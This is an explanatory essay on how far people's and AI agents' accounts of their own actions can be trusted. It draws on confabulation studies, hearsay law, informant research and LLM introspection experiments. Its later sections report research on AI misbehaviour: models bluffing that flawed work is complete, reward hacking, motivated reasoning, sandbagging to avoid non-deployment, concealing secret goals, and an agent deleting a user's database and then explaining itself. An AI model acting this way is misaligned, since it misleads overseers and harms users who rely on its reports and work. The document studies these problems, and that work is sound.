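Split-brain patients provide a more extreme case. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one such patient, known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half controls. When they asked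 why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The half of his brain that produced this answer had received no information about the snow. P.S. could see that he had chosen a shovel, and he came up with a reason for it without any sign of doubt. Very few people have had this operation, so we cannot use his case to estimate how often ordinary people confabulate. But it shows that a person can give a fluent and sincere explanation without having access to the cause.

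### Replies to the sceptics

In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in reply to Nisbett and Wilson that people can report accurately on whatever currently has their attention. If someone thinks aloud while working on a puzzle, and nobody asks her to explain her thoughts, her words follow her thinking fairly well, although talking may slow her down. A report she gives afterward is less reliable because she has to remember what she thought. If the questioner asks why she did something, she may have to infer an answer about things she never attended to. Ericsson and Simon thought many of the failures Nisbett and Wilson described arose this way.

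Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for part of this reply. They wrote that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate, and that people might do better if a researcher coached them and interrupted them in the middle of a decision. Their evidence concerned answers people gave seconds or minutes afterwards, whereas most investigators question people much later.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had asked participants about an effect that only a comparison between groups could reveal. Suppose that 40 of 100 shoppers choose the right-hand pair of stockings, when 25 would be expected to choose it by chance. Position would explain perhaps 15 of those choices, and the other 25 shoppers would be right to deny that it influenced them. Critics also reanalysed the data on the job applicant with different statistics and reported clear evidence that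 the readers had some access to their own judgements.

In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment and added a guided interview that took participants back through the moment of choosing. Participants detected about 80% of the swaps with the interview and about a third without it. Careful questioning can apparently help people recover some of what they leave out when quickly asked why they made a choice.

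*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent and philosophical defence of introspection, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and have mistaken reasoning and recollection for introspection. On this view, the stocking experiment does not discredit introspection, because introspection was never supposed to reveal the causes. The distinction is fair, but it is little help to a court that wants to know somebody's motive, because the court is usually asking about the cause.

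### Which human reports are well placed

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that others do not, including what they are paying attention to, what they feel, what they are planning, and many facts about their own past. They called this knowledge "content" and distinguished it from the process that produces a decision. They also expected people to be right about obvious causes. If a stranger hits a man, the man can correctly say why he dislikes the stranger.

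Training helps too. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can state, at least roughly, how much weight they give to different factors. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to the formal rules that such professionals learn. A mechanic who explains why she suspected the ignition may be reciting the procedure, but her report is still correct if she followed it.

People are badly placed to report small influences that seem irrelevant, such as the order in which they saw things. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. The researchers asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had affected them, and the participants kept denying it.

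People can also forget opinions they once held. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' views on busing, the practice of sending children to schools in other districts to reduce racial segregation. A week or two later, the students joined a group discussion in which another student, working for the researchers, argued against their position. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. When asked to recall their original answers, they remembered opposing it all along, even though the researchers had reminded them that they could check what the students had written. Students who had not joined a discussion remembered their views accurately.

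An investigator can use these findings to choose questions. A loan officer may be able to say that she noticed the applicant's address and felt uneasy about it. She is much less able to say how much the address affected her decision, or whether she would have approved the same application from another part of town. Her account of what she noticed and felt deserves some weight even without corroboration, but to judge the address's effect, an investigator needs to look at the officer's other decisions.

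### Inserting a concept into a model

Researchers can set a language model's inner state and then ask the model about it, which psychologists can rarely do with a person. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this to test introspection, which means reporting an inner state from that state itself, without inferring it from outward behaviour. He works at Anthropic and tested the company's own Claude models.

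A model computes its internal numbers, called activations, in a series of steps called layers. To find the pattern for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to tell him about dust and recorded its activations just before it answered. He then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers that roughly represents dust. He did this for 50 randomly chosen words.

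He then started a new conversation and told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations. He asked if it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. While the model read the question and wrote its reply, he added the numbers for dust to its activations at one layer. The word "dust" appeared nowhere in the text. In the control runs, he asked the same question and added nothing.

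A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before writing the word for the concept, because otherwise it might only have noticed that it had started talking about dust. Another Claude model graded the replies.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of runs when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 control runs. Lindsey also asked the model unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The injections did not make it say yes more often, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

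These figures make a detection much more informative than a denial. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a correct detection is at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. A denial proves very little, because the model missed most of the injections. In one run where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

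The model did much worse without the explanation about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. He also warns that the model may have invented everything in its successful replies except the detection and the name of the concept, including its remark that the thought felt unnaturally intense. These rates may not hold for the models Anthropic has released since.

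### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey requires four things of a report before he counts it as introspective:

- Accuracy: the description of the inner state must be correct.
- Grounding: the description must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model can correctly call itself a language model because its developers trained it to, without examining anything.
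- Internality: the state must influence the report inside the model. If a model reads its last three paragraphs, sees that they are all about bread and concludes that it is preoccupied with bread, it has only done what any reader could do.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must register that it is in the state before it puts this into words. If researchers push a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with the stock phrase "I am thinking about" and then produce the word they pushed.

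The injections provide good evidence of grounding, because the report changes when the researcher changes the state. Requiring the model to report the injection before naming the concept addresses internality. Lindsey admits that he has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition. He asked whether the model noticed a thought, which requires a step beyond saying a word.

Another of his experiments resembles studies of choice blindness. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, then filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked if it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. He then repeated the test, but injected the concept of bread into the model's activations for the earlier sentence. The model more often accepted "bread" as its own answer and made up a reason for it.

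The model therefore had real but limited access to its earlier activations, and used some trace of them to decide whether the word was its own. But an agent can correctly recognise an action as its own and still invent the motive. The model's explanation for the word was false, just as the man's explanation about the earrings was.

### The sum a model did one way and described another

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the answer was somewhere in the nineties. The other worked out the exact last digit, 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

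When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The tracing showed no sign of this method. The model had learned to explain sums from the many human explanations in its training text, but it had learned to do them from a different kind of training, and nothing had forced its explanations to match its method.

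The tracing method is limited because the researchers studied a simplified substitute that only approximates the original model. Still, the example clearly shows a model failing to access its own process, with no hint of dishonesty. The answer was right and the explanation was mathematically sound, but it didn't describe what this model had done. An agent that explains a deleted database by describing how a hurried engineer would have reasoned may be making the same mistake, and nobody can rerun the deletion to check, as they could with the addition.

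### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to answer questions about what it would do in imagined situations, such as what the second letter of its reply to a certain prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions about the first model. The first model was right about half the time, compared with about a third of the time for the second. The researchers concluded that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning that it has information an outsider lacks even after seeing the same behaviour. The advantage held only on simple tasks.

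Siyuan Song and colleagues disagreed in 2025. They asked 21 openly available models which sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences and words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. As Lindsey summarises their argument, models predict similar models well, and every model is most similar to itself. An identical twin might likewise predict a woman's choices better than a stranger could, without seeing into her mind.

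Lindsey thinks that models have an advantage in predicting themselves because each can use its own learned concepts, but that this does not require awareness of what is going on inside them. He prefers to call it self-modelling. A model that can predict its usual behaviour may help an investigator find out how it tends to act, but it does not necessarily have any information about why it acted as it did on a particular occasion.

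### What counts as introspection

Researchers also disagree about how to define introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. In one of their two examples, a Google Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not have read the poem aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan treat the description as an imitation of human writers.

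They accept an answer about temperature, the randomness setting. They set it low and asked another Gemini model to estimate whether it was high or low. The model described its recent replies as consistent and unadventurous, and correctly answered that the temperature was relatively low. The setting had affected the text, which in turn affected the estimate. When the temperature was high, the same question produced a muddled reply stating that the model had no temperature at all.

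A person who read the same replies could have made the same estimate. Song and other colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition later in 2025, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. Lindsey finds this definition more convincing, and it is close to the test Nisbett and Wilson set for people in 1977.

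The looser definition is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a report came about. An investigator should prefer the stricter one, because she can already read the transcript. She can give that transcript to a different model, describe the agent in the third person, and ask why it acted as it did. If the other model gives the same explanation, the explanation may be correct, but the agent's own report adds little evidence for it. If the explanations differ, the agent may have used information the other model lacked, or it may only have guessed differently.

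### Evidence from inside the models

Several papers from 2026 study the mechanisms behind these reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into an openly available 32-billion-parameter model while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through the stored activations for the earlier text.

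The model's probability of answering yes was 0.3% with an injection, hardly more than the 0.2% without one. But the researchers found a strong signal for yes in its later layers, which faded just before the output. They then added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. The probability of yes rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The same document had the opposite effect on a larger model from Meta, reducing its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model's denial may therefore depend on the wording of the prompt, even when the model contains the information.

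*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) examined how a change inside a model leads the model to report it. The researchers gave three small open models a text with ten marked words and injected a concept at one of those words, or at none. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first piece of its answer, so it could not get clues from what it had already written.

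| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Named a position when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The models clearly had some access, but they also raised many more false alarms than Claude had. The success rates are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials.

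They traced the reports to attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. One group, the gate heads, affects whether the model reports a change at all, and another, the router heads, helps select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their undisturbed values, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried information about the position. This supports the view that a model can fail to report a state it has detected.

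Critics doubt that such detection counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues, cited by Zou and colleagues, argue that the model may only be detecting that something is abnormal, as a smoke alarm does. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a form of access if the report depends on the change and is not a direct translation of it into words. Even if they are right, an ordinary motive is not inserted into the model from outside, so a model that can detect an anomaly may still be unable to tell which of its normal computations led it to run a command.

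An experiment from October 2026 asked about something closer to ordinary reasons. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, including Gregor Samsa, who was choosing between washing machines. The researchers gave each character random preferences over five features, such as noise and price. The model saw only which option each character would choose, never a statement of the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how much weight each feature carried.

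Early in training, the model's choices correlated with the hidden preferences at 0.82, but the weights it stated correlated with the weights behind its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. The two versions acted similarly and gave equally confident accounts, but only the later account was accurate. The researchers tested several models from this family, and only the largest learned to describe its weights accurately. Two of the smaller ones tended to get the weights backwards.

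Atkinson and colleagues found that the later version stored the preferences in earlier layers, perhaps where the parts that produce its descriptions could use them. They then trained 32 pairs of models, each with an accurate and an inaccurate reporter, and measured how much the parts that produced the choices overlapped with the parts that produced the reports. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. An investigator might one day use a method like this to check whether a model's account comes from the same source as its conduct, without judging the account itself. At present the method works in one narrow setting and requires full access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders.

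Some access to internal states may also be teachable. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that models do not observe these states during training, and so have little opportunity to learn to report them. Many current models contain hundreds of specialised sub-networks, called experts, and pass each piece of text to a few of them. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert a certain layer had ranked highest for the word "cat", and reports that they learned to do so. He calls this proprioception, after the sense by which people know where their limbs are.

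The training works because a computer can check every answer against what happened inside the model. Nobody has a comparable record of motives to check answers against. A developer could train a model to report accurately on its experts and still not know whether the model's explanations of its decisions had improved.

### Memory and transcripts

A person who explains an act usually remembers the episode. The memory may be faint or altered, as it was for the students who forgot their old opinion, but it can contain things that no record shows, such as a worry the person never mentioned. The information a model can use depends on how the questioner reaches the model.

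| When the questioner asks | What a person can draw on | What a model can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the act | Fresh memory, including private thoughts | The transcript and its activations for that text |
| Late in a long session | Somewhat weaker memory | The same, or only a summary if the harness has shortened the text |
| Weeks later | Memory that may have changed to fit later beliefs | An unchanged transcript, if someone saved it |
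| In a new session without the transcript | The same memory as before | Only what the questioner types |

A saved transcript has one advantage over human memory. If someone loads the full text into the same version of the model, the software will compute almost the same activations as before, however much time has passed. The experiments with injected concepts suggest that models can sometimes use these earlier activations, though Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence of this in the models they tested. A newer version of the model will compute different activations from the same text, so any account it gives of the earlier version's conduct is in effect based on another model's record.

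The transcript may also be incomplete, because some harnesses remove the chain of thought from earlier turns. Even a complete chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer. An investigator should find out exactly what text was in the model's context when it gave its explanation, just as she would ask whether a human witness had read the police report before making a statement.

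In a new session, the model has no record of the earlier conversation unless the product has a memory feature that supplies it. Suppose the owner of a deleted database opens a new chat the next morning and asks the same model why it deleted his data. Without such a feature, the model has only the user's claim that it deleted something. A well-trained model may reply that it has no record of the event. A model may also apologise and give a detailed reason, but that reason is a guess about what such agents generally do.

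## Ask what the source gains by saying it

A source who knows the truth may still have a reason to say something else. Most listeners already discount a driver's claim that the light was green and believe a driver who says it was red. Suppose that 95% of drivers who had a green light say so, and that 80% of those who ran a red light also say it was green. The claim is then only about 1.2 times as likely from a driver who had a green light as from one who ran a red light, so it is almost no evidence that the light was green. If the other 20% of drivers who ran a red light admit it, and only 1 in 200 of those who had a green light says it was red, the admission is 40 times as likely when it is true as when it is false.

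The admission is strong evidence only because innocent drivers hardly ever make it. If some benefit led 10% of them to say the light was red, the ratio would drop from 40 to 2. So an investigator has to ask what this source could gain from a false admission in this situation.

### The exception for statements against interest

American courts built a rule of evidence on this reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. One exception, in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, applies when the speaker is unavailable, for instance because he has died or refuses to testify. The statement must be so damaging to his money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it was true.

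The test covers honesty and leaves access aside. A man may sincerely believe that his shot killed someone when another man's shot did.

In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs corroboration. Since an amendment took effect in December 2024, judges must consider both the circumstances in which the speaker made the statement and other evidence for and against it. If a stranger confesses to the crime, for example, the judge must ask what might have motivated him and whether anything places him near the scene. Some federal courts had previously refused to consider such outside evidence.

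States differ on this. According to the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), Colorado law still limited judges to considering the statement's own circumstances when a committee discussed a similar change. New Jersey Courts don't require the speaker to be unavailable or the statement to be corroborated, but they admit such a statement against a criminal defendant only if the defendant made it.

### The confession of Reginald Harris

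People often mix damaging admissions with claims that help them. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the damaging parts of such a statement make the rest more believable. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving on a highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases in the boot of his rental car. Harris told a federal drug agent that the cocaine belonged to Fredel Williamson, that he had got it from a Cuban man, and that he was to leave it in a certain dumpster.

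When the agent began to arrange a delivery to the dumpster under police watch, Harris jumped up and said the story wasn't true. He now said Williamson had been driving ahead of him in another car, had turned back after the stop and seen the police searching the boot. Harris said he had lied because he was afraid of Williamson. He would not let the agent record him and would not sign a statement. At Williamson's trial he refused to testify, so the agent told the jury what Harris had said.

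The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have examined each remark separately. Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine would clearly qualify for the exception, because it gave up his only defence. Naming Williamson as the owner did Harris little extra harm, and he may have expected a shorter sentence for it, since minor participants often receive one if they help to convict the organiser. Justice O'Connor wrote that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Harris had done this in his first story, which combined his admission with an invented dumpster delivery.

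Four of the justices would have excluded everything Harris said, because the police had caught him with enough cocaine for a minimum sentence of 12 years and admitting his involvement did him very little further harm. Three others thought the Court had read the exception too narrowly. Justice Scalia, who joined the majority, added that a remark can be against the speaker's interest even when it names somebody else, as when a gangster describes how his own extortion racket works.

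Context can also make an innocent-sounding remark damaging. "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment" does not admit a crime, but it may lead the police to the murder weapon. An investigator can use the Court's method and go through a confession sentence by sentence, asking whether each one made the speaker's position worse. In Harris's case, she would also find physical evidence that did not depend on his word. The luggage bore the initials of Williamson's sister, and the rental agreement listed Williamson as an additional driver.

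The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the problem in *Lilly v. Virginia* (1999), noting its special suspicion of confessions in custody that implicate a codefendant. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use an absent accomplice's statement to the police unless the defendant has had a chance to cross-examine the accomplice. The reasoning in *Williamson* now matters most for remarks to friends, relatives and cellmates, and for anyone weighing a confession outside court.

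### Why people make false statements that harm them

Someone may accept a penalty to spare a person they care about, as Vicky Pryce did when she claimed to have been driving her husband's car. In *United States v. Lozado* (FindLaw), a defendant on trial for possessing ammunition as a convicted felon offered a statement from his brother-in-law, who had claimed the ammunition as his own. The trial court excluded the statement, and the jury convicted the defendant. A brother-in-law may be telling the truth in such a case, but he has a motive to lie that a stranger would not have.

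A ruinous confession can also seem to be in the speaker's interest at the time. An exhausted suspect may confess to end the questioning, and one who hopes for a deal may think an admission is worth the consequences. Harris's agent testified that he had promised only to report any cooperation to the prosecutor. Even without a bargain, that promise gave Harris a reason to have something to offer.

The investigator should judge the speaker's interest by what the speaker believed at the time. If he did not know that the act was a crime, or thought he had immunity, he may have thought that admitting it would not hurt him.

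### Cooperating witnesses and jailhouse informants

A cooperating witness describes a crime he took part in, usually in return for a lighter sentence or dropped charges. He knows more about the crime than most witnesses, and prosecutors can hardly prove a conspiracy without such people. But he can also use what he knows to lie convincingly, for example by describing a robbery accurately and changing only who held the gun. Federal sentencing guidelines let a judge reduce a sentence for "substantial assistance" against another offender, but the prosecution has to request the reduction, so the witness depends on the approval of the side that calls him.

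A jailhouse informant reports that another prisoner confessed to him. His account of his own conduct covers whether he had that conversation and what he has received or expects to receive for describing it. He can invent a confession without having taken part in the crime if he can learn some facts about it. In 1988 the informant Leslie Vernon White showed the authorities in Los Angeles how he got such facts. He telephoned official agencies from jail, posed as someone in law enforcement, and collected enough details about a murder case to invent a convincing confession by a man he had never met. A grand jury that investigated the county's use of informants reported widespread abuse in 1990.

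Estimates of how often such witnesses figure in wrongful convictions depend on the cases and on the definition of an informant.

| Who counted | Cases | Share with incentivised witnesses or informants |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions, winter 2004–05 | 111 people cleared after death sentences | 46%, counting any witness with an incentive to lie |
| Brandon Garrett, *Convicting the Innocent* (2011) | The first 250 people cleared by DNA in the United States | 21%, counting informants of all kinds |
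| National Registry of Exonerations, 2015 | About 1,600 exonerations for all crimes | 8%, counting only jailhouse informants |

The share is highest in murder cases, probably because the victim cannot testify and the police are under pressure to find someone who can. Like the figures on false confessions, these do not show how likely a particular informant is to be lying.

Jurors may not discount a witness's testimony even when they know he gained something by giving it. In 2008, Jeffrey Neuschatz and colleagues gave mock jurors a summary of a murder trial. In some versions, a witness testified that the defendant had confessed to him. The witness was an accomplice, a jailhouse informant or an ordinary member of the public, and some jurors learned that he had received an incentive. The reported confession raised the conviction rate, but information about the incentive did not lower it. Neuschatz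 and colleagues suggested that people tend to explain what someone says by his character and overlook his circumstances. Their participants read a short text and did not deliberate, so a real jury that watches a skilled cross-examination may do better.

Incentives change what informants say. In 2010 Jessica Swanner and Denise Beike adapted the experiment in which a computer appears to crash, and asked participants to report whether another person had admitted causing the crash. Offering an incentive increased false reports of a confession but not true ones. The incentive therefore made these reports weaker evidence, as minimisation and leniency did for confessions in the cheating experiment.

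### Disclosure, reliability hearings and tracking

In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the case against John Giglio depended almost entirely on testimony from Robert Taliento, a bank teller who said they had passed forged money orders together. One prosecutor had promised Taliento that he would not face charges if he cooperated. Another prosecutor tried the case, apparently unaware of the promise, and told the jury that nobody had made one. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the prosecution must disclose such promises when the witness's reliability may decide the case, and that one prosecutor's promise counts as the government's.

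Disclosure helps less when the benefit is vague. A prosecutor can wait until after the trial to settle what a witness will get, which lets the witness truthfully testify that he has no deal. The investigator should ask what the witness hopes for as well as what anyone promised him. She should also find out who controls the benefit, and whether the witness would still receive it if his evidence cleared the defendant.

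Several states have added further safeguards. Since 2003, Illinois has required judges to hold a hearing before a jailhouse informant testifies in a capital case, and a 2018 law extended the hearings to other serious crimes, including murder. The prosecution must show that the informant is more likely than not to be reliable, and must also disclose his criminal record, any benefits, any retraction, and other cases in which he has testified. Since 2017, Texas has required prosecutors' offices to record their use of jailhouse informants, and Connecticut created a statewide tracking system in 2019.

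Tracking gives listeners the kind of record Hume thought they needed. A prisoner who says a cellmate confessed to him may sound believable, but much less so if he has said the same about three other cellmates in three other counties. Hearings and tracking do not replace corroboration, which some courts also require for accomplices' testimony.

### What training rewarded

A language model that answers an owner's questions after an incident normally gains nothing by its answer. Nobody pays it, and answering usually doesn't change the numbers inside it. But it learned its habits of speech from training that rewarded some answers over others. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An investigator should therefore ask what kind of statement would have scored well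 in training, just as she would ask what a human source stands to gain.

Scoring systems often reward apparent success because they cannot distinguish it from real success. If an agent reports that it has fixed a program, and the scorer checks only a few tests, a false report of a complete repair may score as high as a true one. After enough such training, the agent may describe its work favourably whether or not the description is accurate. Researchers can later measure how often that happens by comparing agents' reports with their transcripts.

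An investigator should also ask what the source gains by apologizing. A person's confession carries weight partly because he can be punished for it. The PocketOS agent faced no punishment, and training on human ratings may have rewarded contrite answers to angry users. Its admission therefore doesn't deserve the extra weight given to a confession that puts the speaker at risk, though the log may still prove parts of it true.

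Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward for an unchecked claim teaches a model to bluff. In one task, they showed small models short programs, half of them with a bug, and asked whether each program was correct. A model that answered "correct" received a fixed reward *b* without any check. A model that answered "buggy" received a reward *r* only if it also gave an input on which the program failed. On a buggy program, bluffing "correct" therefore always earned the model *b*, while an honest attempt earned it *r* only if it found such an input, which it did with probability *p*.

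The average reward was therefore *b* for the bluff and *p* × *r* for the honest attempt. Training should favour honesty when *p* × *r* is greater than *b*. One model's inputs worked in 73.5% of its attempts before training, so on this calculation the reward for a success had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of models and tasks, including logic problems and school mathematics. They counted a model's honesty as collapsed if it gave the honest answer at most 20% of the time when bluffing was possible. Honesty did not collapse in any training run with a ratio above 1. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model became better at producing valid evidence before bluffing took over. But when the reward for finding bugs was very high, at a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct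 programs buggy.

On one of the logic tasks, a probe could still read the right answer from the model's internal numbers after its honesty had fallen sharply, so training had changed what the model said without removing that information. These models were judging material they were given, not reporting on their own conduct, but a developer creates the same incentive by rewarding a model for saying "the task is complete" without reliably checking that it is.

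### Reasoning that defends a trained habit

Training can also affect the reasons a model gives. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what happens when instructions forbid what training has rewarded. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for preferring safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs, respectively. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and they trained it on the best and worst of them.

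Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models a "constitution", a set of principles in their instructions that called for the opposite behaviour. As training progressed, the models followed these principles less and wrote more strained arguments for what they did. One model, told to favour the greatest long-term benefit, chose the immediate payoff and reasoned that it might not need the money in a year. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning toward a conclusion already chosen. Models trained to prefer safe options argued in the opposite direction from models trained to prefer risky ones, which suggests that the trained preference was driving the arguments.

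A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 examples and gave the same score as Gemini on 27 and a score within one point on 46. The researchers also used an untrained copy of Llama as a monitor to decide whether each answer followed the constitution. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly spotted a violation when it saw only the final answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. Gemini made this mistake much less often, in at most 2 cases out of about 60.

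An investigator should compare the agent's conduct with its instructions and write down her conclusion before she reads its explanation. Even an accurate chain of thought can mislead her, because the reasoning it records may have been slanted from the start.

The results come from single runs of one small model, and its training contained only examples that conflicted with the later principles. The main instructions also asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which makes rationalisation more likely. When Howe and Carroll told the model simply to follow the constitution, it obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training.

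### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

Developers have tried to solve this problem by changing the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. A trained confession is a second output in which a model reports on its own compliance and is rewarded only for honesty. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user. Its training scores this answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety, style and other qualities.
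2. A new instruction asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A separate scoring model rates the report for completeness and accuracy.
5. The training applies that score to the report alone, so an admission cannot lower the reward for the original answer.

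In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences, but these counts were often wrong. In its report, it admitted it had not met the requirement.

The scoring model does not know for certain whether the original answer broke a rule. OpenAI's researchers expect honesty to score better anyway, because a true admission is usually easier to support than a lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming task where the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer. Cheating is the better strategy for the answer, but the model should still score higher on the report by being honest if an honest account of the cheating would convince the scorer more than 50% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov make the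 same kind of comparison, though here the odds are more favourable to the truth.

OpenAI tested the idea with a weak scoring model that was bad at counting words. During training, the model being trained learned to exploit this weakness in its main answers. The same scorer graded the reports, yet the share of failures that the trained model admitted rose to nearly 100%. Word counts suit the method because a scorer can check a failure once the report points to it. The scorer can check much less of a claim about why the model cheated, so the reward may favour whichever reason sounds most plausible.

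### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI evaluated the model on tests designed to provoke cheating, hallucination, scheming and disobedience, using kinds of tasks the model had not been trained on. Averaged across these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Quartz reported that the model fails to confess about 4.4% of the time when it breaks the rules, which is a different and more flattering claim. It is unclear which of the two The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports.

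The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. Suppose there were 1,000 cases, with 44 unconfessed violations. The model hid 8.8% of its violations if it broke the rules in 500 cases, but 44% if it broke them in only 100. An investigator who already knows that an agent broke a rule needs the share of violations it hid and the model's rate of false confessions.

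Barak and colleagues later compared the model's reports before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, the training made little difference because the reports were already mostly correct. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often named the misconduct and said it had broken a specific requirement, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure.

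The reports got worse in one test, where the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The model sometimes gave wrong answers deliberately to stay below the limit, a practice called sandbagging. In most of the cases counted as failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid the limit.

OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty cannot fix the second problem, since a model cannot report a mistake it has not noticed. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the questions in the report honestly and still fail to mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. They suggest that a model may benefit from access to its earlier internal states, but in January 2026 they had not yet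 tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. The experiment was fairly small, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept.

### Other ways to train an honest report

Admitting small errors may teach a model to admit larger ones. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks with instructions to pursue a goal, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and to keep that goal secret.

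The original model always denied having a hidden goal when the researchers asked it directly. The trained model admitted it in almost every case, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. The training did not make the model less likely to carry out its secret instructions.

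The model could easily read those instructions in its own context. A motive that arose in training and appears nowhere in the text would be a harder test. Li and colleagues also found that the model disclosed more when they asked a multiple-choice question before open ones, which is the reverse of good practice with a human witness. An investigator who uses that order should check the false-admission rate for her own wording.

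In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of numbers added to a model, to review the model's answers. The adapter is switched on only after the model has answered, so training it to be honest cannot change the answer. They tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented scoring preferences, such as one for mentioning the population of countries, and to deny doing so.

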